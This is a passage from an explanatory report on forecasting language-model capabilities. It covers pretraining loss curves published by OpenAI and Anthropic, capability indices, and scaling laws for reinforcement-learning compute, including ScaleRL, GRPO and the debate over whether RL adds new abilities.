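Some jumps in test scores don't come from the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes that shared the same training data and tokenizer. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU, scores stayed at chance until loss fell below a threshold of about 2.2, and the threshold remained when the researchers used smoother metrics. This is good evidence that loss tracks ability better than model size does for a fixed training recipe, but it doesn't help locate thresholds that no model has crossed yet.

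### Forecasts made from smaller models

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company based the prediction on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, using a power law that levels off at a minimum loss.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and extrapolated the average of these logarithms, rather than the pass rate itself. The negative of this average followed a power law in compute. Taking logarithms reverses the calculation in the table above, since the logarithm of the bottom row is a multiple of the loss, which changes smoothly with compute.

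The prediction was close on the 23 problems that OpenAI plotted. But the method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so small models must solve each problem at least occasionally, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecasts. GPT-4 also did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had scored lower as they got larger. Extending that trend would have predicted a lower score for GPT-4, but it scored higher.

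Meta forecast Llama 3's test scores in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It fitted one curve relating compute to the probability the model gives to correct answers, and a second relating that probability to the share of questions the model gets right. Its small experimental models could not show the upper part of the second curve, so Meta also fitted it to its older, stronger Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the combined forecast covered four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score.

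These are cases that developers chose to publish. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on 46 tasks and found that the relationship between loss and score was regular enough to extrapolate in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores jumped, rose and then fell, got worse as loss improved, or were too noisy to show any trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared to give better results on a task.

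The 39% figure comes from models that are small by current standards, and many scored close to chance on the harder tasks, so the failure rate may be lower for large models. Forecasts of average performance across many tasks are also more accurate than forecasts of single tasks, because some of the irregularities cancel out. But forecasters usually care about a particular ability, where the irregularities matter.

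*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026) estimates how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses several thousand test results from publicly available models. Because many of those models use their compute inefficiently, it fits an S-curve to the scores near the top at each compute level rather than to the average. Curves fitted to older models still describe newer ones for most kinds of test, but in mathematical reasoning the score attainable with the same pretraining compute rose each year. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone therefore goes out of date fastest in mathematics, where developers have improved the later stages of training the most.

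### OpenAI's loss curve

All this work relied on models whose developers share their data, or on the few results that a company chose to release. In November 2026 Pachocki published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models to support a proposal that AI companies use this measure to set shared limits on development. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For every model since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

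The curve covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Overfeed.news reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model behind the mathematical results. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the AI publication 机器之心 gives more exact values for some later models. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has a loss of 0.732.

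Cotra and Denain found a break in February 2026, after which their fitted line is 7.1 times as steep, with a slope of 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few points, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

Loss also fell unevenly before the break, although the line shows a steady decline. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart. At the line's rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Loss then hardly moved for a long time. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Loss began to fall steeply in early 2026.

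Part of that shape could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more text into each token, loss per token rises by 5% even when the predictions are equally good. That could have hidden an improvement in 2024, but it could not have produced the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that fits less text into each token.

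Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code overstates their ability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this, because it found strong correlations between publicly available models' losses on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous collection. The correlations between individual datasets were weaker, however, so results on one company's codebase may be less representative. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), at the Allen Institute for AI, built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code because a good fit to one kind does not guarantee a good fit to the others.

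If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the date of the break. On this account, OpenAI then had far more computing hardware than its earlier runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another, such as AI systems speeding up the research, is shown to be better.

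Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published in reply to Pachocki, allow a rough check because OpenAI's backlog should not affect another company's curve. Each company tests on its own code, so only the changes in slope are comparable, not the absolute values. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between the first two models and 0.031 a year between the last two.

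Anthropic's loss therefore fell about 75% faster in the later period, far short of seven times faster. 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The loss of the three unreleased models does fall quickly, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short period for judging a trend. The comparison favours gw's explanation. Pretraining has improved faster at both companies, and most of the sharp break in OpenAI's trend is probably due to how little its loss had changed before.

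### Whether pretraining had plateaued

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators took this to mean that the scaling laws had stopped working.

The claim was close to the truth as a description of OpenAI's releases. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, in the middle of the supposed plateau. It predicted text better than GPT-4o, with a loss of 0.876 compared with 0.904.

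The claim was wrong as a forecast, since loss fell by more in 2026 than in the previous three years. Raschka, who had argued throughout that pretraining was not plateauing, says it was boring and that most of the attention was on reinforcement learning. On this view, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, and the later stages let the model use it.

The plateau appeared in a plot of loss against dates, which goes flat whenever a company stops training larger models or fails in an attempt to train one. To show that the scaling law had broken, someone would have to train a model with the same methods and much more compute, and find a loss well above the predicted one. None of the published figures shows this. The steep fall in 2026 doesn't confirm the law either, because it is also plotted against dates rather than compute.

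It is tempting to work backwards and ask how much extra compute the fall represents. The answer depends almost entirely on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company knows. The table below takes the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit (0.178, for web text) and tries three invented floors:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4o | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Compute needed with unchanged methods |
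|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.361 | 6.5 times as much |
| 0.60 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 36 times as much |
| 0.70 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 880 times as much |

Methods did change, so compute probably grew less than any correct version of this calculation would show. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. In the same account, Kaplan says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute now predicts a model's ability much less well than the model's loss does. If so, a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute each training run used would still have missed most of the improvement.

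### Equal loss and unequal ability

To compare loss with ability across many models, researchers need one number for ability. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests using a statistical method called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ, and each test gets a difficulty b and a slope a. A model's expected score on a test follows an S-curve in a × (θ − b) and is 50% when θ equals b. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were evaluated on different tests, provided enough other models' results link those tests. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

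Anthropic has its own version of the public ECI, called the AECI. According to the web notes *Epoch AI*, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores because few results link the internal tests to the external ones.

Kaplan set these scores beside the published losses. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports:

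| Model | Loss (each company's own code) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

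The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, much of it due to RL. That is larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives nearly identical figures.

A model can predict better than another and still score lower. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. There is a smaller gap of the same kind between two Anthropic models. An unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 compared with 177.4).

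Loss still separates the early models from the late ones. Every model in the table with a loss near 0.9 on OpenAI's code, or 0.28 on Anthropic's, scores below 150, and every model with a much lower loss scores about 170 or more. Over the last three unreleased Anthropic models, the two measures moved together, with loss going from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225 and AECI from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. Some of that agreement is there simply because both measures improve over time. The companies were also improving RL throughout, and the table cannot separate the two effects. (It isn't a fair contest between the companies either, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

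Loss also depends on details that have little to do with ability. 机器之心 lists several from Kaplan's post. A developer can lower the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train a model that generates text by a method other than predicting the next token. Formatting the test text differently from the training text also raises the loss. Any of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Kaplan worries that companies would exploit this if loss became a limit, but it also matters for forecasting because companies change such details between models for ordinary reasons.

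Improvements in ability and loss have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of its four measures of capability accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat in that period. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, their loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but growth in their ECI scores did not speed up to match.

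Epoch AI found the acceleration in tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. It found none in the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a test that allows five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools. Recent RL training has not concentrated on tasks of that kind. But the WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

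nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), adds that the two companies did not accelerate together. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks show the arrival of large-scale RL, which Anthropic reached later. That would fit the loss curves, since neither company's loss shows a sudden change at the moment its capability scores sped up.

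METR proposed an explanation for the 2026 mismatch in a research note, which Techkoll covered in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Some models benefit more than others from writing more tokens before they answer. This benefit doesn't affect loss, which is measured on predictions made without any reasoning beforehand, but it counts for a lot in a capability index. A model's index score therefore depends on both how well it predicts and how well it uses extra tokens. If models' use of extra tokens improved quickly while loss was flat, and more slowly once loss began to fall, the index could follow a fairly straight line throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its full reports.

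### How much models improve at a fixed loss

The examples from OpenAI and Anthropic show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but a few chosen pairs can't show how much of overall progress happens that way. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the underlying base model's loss on text published after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict the ECI score from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date.

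The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Its date term is 6.9 ECI points a year, so a model should score about 6.9 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. The date term is 52% of that, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, so roughly half of the pace of progress would have continued if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

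OpenAI's figures are similar. The AECI rose by 49 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 22 of those points (45%) had been gained by o3, which had almost the same loss as GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because RL also contributed to the other 27 points.

There are good reasons not to treat 52% as a constant. The release date stands in for everything that changed over 18 months, including heavier RL, longer reasoning and any training aimed at the tests in the index. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, which makes the effects of release date and loss hard to separate with only 19 models. Ivanov found that simple changes to the method made little difference to the result. Restricting the analysis to one company's models could change it more, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Ivanov says it is unknown whether the result applies to the most capable closed models. The estimate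 also comes from a period when companies could improve both stages. If pretraining stopped improving, they would put more effort into RL, which could raise the rate or use up the easy gains sooner.

There is also no strict logical link between loss and ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. In real models, good prediction and ability do go together, but this connection comes from how developers train models and can weaken when they change their methods.

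Loss is most useful for forecasting when the rest of the training recipe is fixed. If two base models share a tokenizer, similar data and the same later training, the one with the lower loss will usually do better on a broad average of tests. Loss can rank base models before anyone has spent money on RL, and it keeps falling after scores on ordinary tests have reached their ceilings. But it is a poor guide to how capable a finished model will be, and a very poor one to when a particular ability will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the risks of AI, remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss axis.

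That remark also applies to OpenAI's next forecast. The company expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, overfeed.news reports. If loss falls from GPT-6.2 Astra's level at the rate seen since February 2026, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027. At the slower rate of the years before, that would happen in the second half of 2029. Better data on compute and methods could narrow that range, but would not show what a model with a loss of 0.70 can do.

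## How results grow with reinforcement-learning compute

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL), so forecasters need a separate curve for RL compute. Researchers have fitted several curves that predict well when extrapolated to slightly more compute, but each describes one model trained on one set of tasks.

### The training loop

For tasks whose answers a computer can check, the most common published method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which Wolfe describes in detail. It repeats four steps:

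1. The model writes several separate attempts at each problem in a batch. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.
2. A checker gives each attempt a score, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Tasks with no checkable answer need some other source of scores.)
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
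4. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others less likely. The adjusted model writes the next attempts.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a wrong attempt contains nine good steps and one bad one, the update makes all ten less likely. Good steps become more likely overall only because they appear more often in correct attempts.

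If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Very hard problems therefore take a lot of compute to learn from. When a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, a group of 16 contains a success only 15% of the time.

Most of the hardware time in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of their 80 GPUs for generation and 16 for updating the parameters. The split by number of operations would be roughly the reverse, because learning from a token takes up to three times as many operations as generating it. Generation takes longer because a model has to generate tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished attempt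 at once. This is one reason RL studies often measure compute in GPU-hours instead of FLOP.

Reinforcement learning provides little training signal for the compute it uses. Each of Khatri and colleagues' standard updates used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and an attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens. An update could therefore require up to 11 million tokens to produce 768 right-or-wrong grades.

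Attempts also finish at different times, so GPUs can sit idle until the slowest one ends. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes a system that avoids this by starting new problems whenever a GPU is free and swapping in updated parameters even in the middle of an attempt. Together these changes make RL more than four times as fast as standard implementations.

### A curve with a ceiling

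Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, proposed this law for the pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

It is the usual saturating S-curve with an added starting level, R₀, which is the pass rate before RL. A is still the ceiling and B the steepness. The midpoint, C_mid, is now the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.

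Take an invented run that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with B = 1 | 23.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| Pass rate with B = 2 | 20.4% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With B = 1, increasing compute from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 3. Well past the midpoint, the law is approximately A − D/C^B, where C is compute and D is a constant. This curve has the same shape as the pretraining loss curve turned upside down, with a ceiling, A, instead of a floor.

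To test the law, Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems for validation and trained repeatedly on the rest. After every 100 updates, they measured the pass rate on the validation problems, with 16 attempts at each. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

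Some choices changed the ceiling, including the numerical precision of the last layer. The GPUs that write attempts and the GPUs that update the parameters run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These small mismatches distort the update, which relies on the ratio between the two probabilities. Doing the last layer's arithmetic with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

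The choice of loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes, also affected results. An older one, DAPO, can drop a token from the update once its probability has moved beyond a set limit. Wolfe points out that the dropped tokens can be rare ones that capture key reasoning steps. ScaleRL uses CISPO, which keeps such tokens but caps their weight, and which had a much higher ceiling in the early comparisons.

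Larger models, longer attempts and larger batches also raised the ceiling. The table shows the constants that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with a margin of about 2 points on each ceiling:

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid, GPU-hours) | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
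| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches slow the run down at first, so a researcher who compared them in a short experiment would reject both.

Other choices, such as how the program normalises advantages, how it averages over tokens, and whether it penalises long answers, mostly changed the speed. But in the small runs, dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling, although the paper's summary lists the choice and order of problems among the choices that affect only speed. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceiling almost always stayed within the margin of error, even with the old loss function or without the 32-bit arithmetic. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and one fix can make another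 unnecessary.

### The 100,000 GPU-hour forecast

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extrapolated it to the rest. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%.

The predicted eventual pass rate depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same range, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted 100%. When the fit excluded data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted 74%, while the S-curve predicted 64.5% in both cases.

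But the forecast covered only a small part of the model's improvement. By the fitted constants, the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000, so the second half of the run can have added at most about 3 percentage points. The forecast for Llama 4 Scout ran from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or from 90% of the total gain to 98%. These tests show that developers can predict roughly where a run will level off once its curve has started to bend, which helps them decide whether to continue, but not that they can predict the ceiling any earlier.

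The law also applies only to runs that stay stable, and many do not. In these experiments, training usually broke down when 10% to 15% of attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. A run with a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours.

### Curves without a ceiling

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a different curve, in which the model's pass rate on its training tasks grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Researchers call this relationship the log-linear law, and it has no ceiling. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly.

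The two laws are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. The invented run above, with B = 1, passes through 33.3%, 40.0% and 46.7% at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. A straight line fits those three points perfectly:

| GPU-hours | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 46.7% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| Straight line | 46.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

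The predictions differ by 1.3 points at twice the fitted compute, which is less than the error margin on Khatri and colleagues' ceilings. They differ by 9 points at eight times the fitted compute.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison on a real model, Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws, the straight line and the S-curve, to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the copy trained on both levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The better law therefore depended on the training data, and the early fits did not show which law would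 be better.

Both laws forecast mathematics scores and the average over all tests well, up to about twice the compute used to fit them. Forecasts for coding and planning were more often wrong. Individual tests were less predictable than the average, as they are for pretraining.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how the curve changes with model size. They used RL to train 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law concerns the failure rate F, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong:

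log F = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the failure rate by about 21%, for example from 50% to 40%. Efficiency grows with size but approaches a limit: k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N), where N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half the maximum efficiency, K_max. Constants fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the progress of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

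Efficiency improved only slightly above 32 billion parameters. At low compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because it could make more updates with the same compute. Tan and colleagues tested no larger models, so the limit on efficiency is an extrapolation.

Tan and colleagues' law implies that the failure rate eventually approaches zero, which seems to contradict the ceilings of 61% to 71% in Khatri and colleagues' work. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues' runs, which used at most around 10²⁰ FLOP each, ended before performance began to level off. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to data that included the early part of their longest run, it also implied a perfect score.

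### Problems, attempts and updates

Developers divide pretraining compute between parameters and tokens, and they must also decide how to divide RL compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures RL compute as the total number of attempts the model writes, which is the number of problems in a batch times the attempts at each problem times the number of updates. Its experiments varied all three, with 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem, and used about 120,000 GPU-hours.

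The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With fewer attempts per problem, the model learns quickly at first because the same compute allows more updates, but it stops improving sooner. On fairly easy problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time before training, 512 attempts per problem worked best at the largest budgets, and more attempts brought no further gain. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time before training, the best number was lower. When the number of attempts is high, much of the compute goes to hard problems that the model never solves. The number of problems per batch mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

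More attempts mainly raised the share of the easy problems that the model solved in all four tries. They also raised the share of the hard problems that it solved at least once in four tries.

Larger groups also reduced interference, which occurs when an update that helps with one problem hurts performance on another. After training with small groups, the model almost never solved some easy problems that it had solved at least 30% of the time before. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

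The size of the problem set limits these gains. With 6,000 training problems, 512 attempts gave the best results at high budgets. With only 500 problems, the best number was 256, and 512 made validation results worse because the model overfitted. However, Tan and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model learned about as much from a small set repeated 25 times as from a large set seen once, though it overfitted at 100 repetitions.

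### What the curves hold fixed

Khatri and colleagues' law applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. A developer who switches to a better base model or adds harder problems starts a new curve with a new ceiling, so the 61% ceiling is not a limit on RL in general. Forecasting several years ahead requires a law for how ceilings move as developers change the model and the tasks. No such law is established, and Khatri and colleagues list it as future work. Interconnects adds that their study doesn't cover how different data would change the curves, and that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to solve most problems of the kind they used just by imitating worked solutions.

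For these reasons, Interconnects describes RL curves as a tool for choosing between training methods, and as less informative about models in general than pretraining laws. Pretraining laws help developers configure a large run they can't try out first, while RL curves help them decide which of several runs to continue.

The validation problems were also of the same kind as the training problems. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, the pass rate on validation problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stopped improving. Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics and found steady gains on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition questions. Gains in coding and science were marginal, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics rose in some cases and fell in others, and the scores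 of two model families trained on the same problems often moved in opposite directions on the same test. A smooth RL curve for mathematics is therefore of little use for predicting how the same compute affects performance on other tasks.

RL forecasts over larger increases in compute have succeeded in simpler settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks at Google DeepMind and predicted performance at up to 100 times more compute. The average game score did not extrapolate well, but an Elo rating, the system used in chess, did. They calculated it by checking which of two agents scored higher on the same level. Ratings rose by 224 to 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it about 79% of the time.

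The right measure made progress look smoother, as it did for the jumps in test scores that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined. But even with that measure, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute in one of the two games, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments.

### New ability or greater reliability

RL could raise a model's pass rate by teaching it to solve new kinds of problems, or by making it succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally. The difference matters for forecasts because gains from reliability end once the model solves every problem within its reach on every try. Further progress would then have to come from better pretraining or some other source of new ability.

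Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models by giving each many tries at the same problems. They measured coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The RL-trained models did better on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version did.

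An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 40% of tries and problem B on 2%, and RL raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to 0%. The average pass rate rises from 21% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model will solve only A.

With enough tries, a model can also reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, they checked 25 of the hardest that the base model had answered correctly at least once, and found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The RL-trained model produced sound reasoning for 23 out of 25. These samples are small, but the coding results agree, and passing a full set of program tests by guessing is nearly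 impossible. The base models also assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make a model's existing solutions more likely and add no new ones. They expect that larger-scale RL, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might change this.

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than was usual at the time. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable. The trained model used solution strategies that its base model had not shown, and it rivalled larger models on some tests.

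*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a mechanism for such gains. A model cannot learn from a problem that it never solves, but it can learn the separate steps from easier problems and then combine them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It can in principle solve the whole problem, but it succeeds only about once in a million tries, too rarely for anyone to see. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 12% of the time.

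By 2026 there was good evidence that RL can either lower or raise coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of tries. After RL on mathematics, Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model had lower coverage than its base model on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, coverage at 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%, and the single-try pass rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. Coverage tended to grow where the base model's coverage was low.

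They also compared the strategies in the two models' solutions to 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL-trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies. In their mathematical model of RL, training only changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has, and this alone can make coverage grow or shrink. The change in coverage depends on the problems that a model solves about once in k tries, because a small change in their success rate determines whether they count as solved.

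Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution the gain from RL arises. RL had raised a small Qwen model's pass rate on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This raised the pass rate to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, produced 35% of the gain. The base model with substituted tokens also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model.

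This supports Yue and colleagues' view for this model, since the base model could do nearly all of the work. But 4% of an average solution is about 250 tokens, which the base model did not choose by itself, and knowing which step to take next is a large part of solving a problem.

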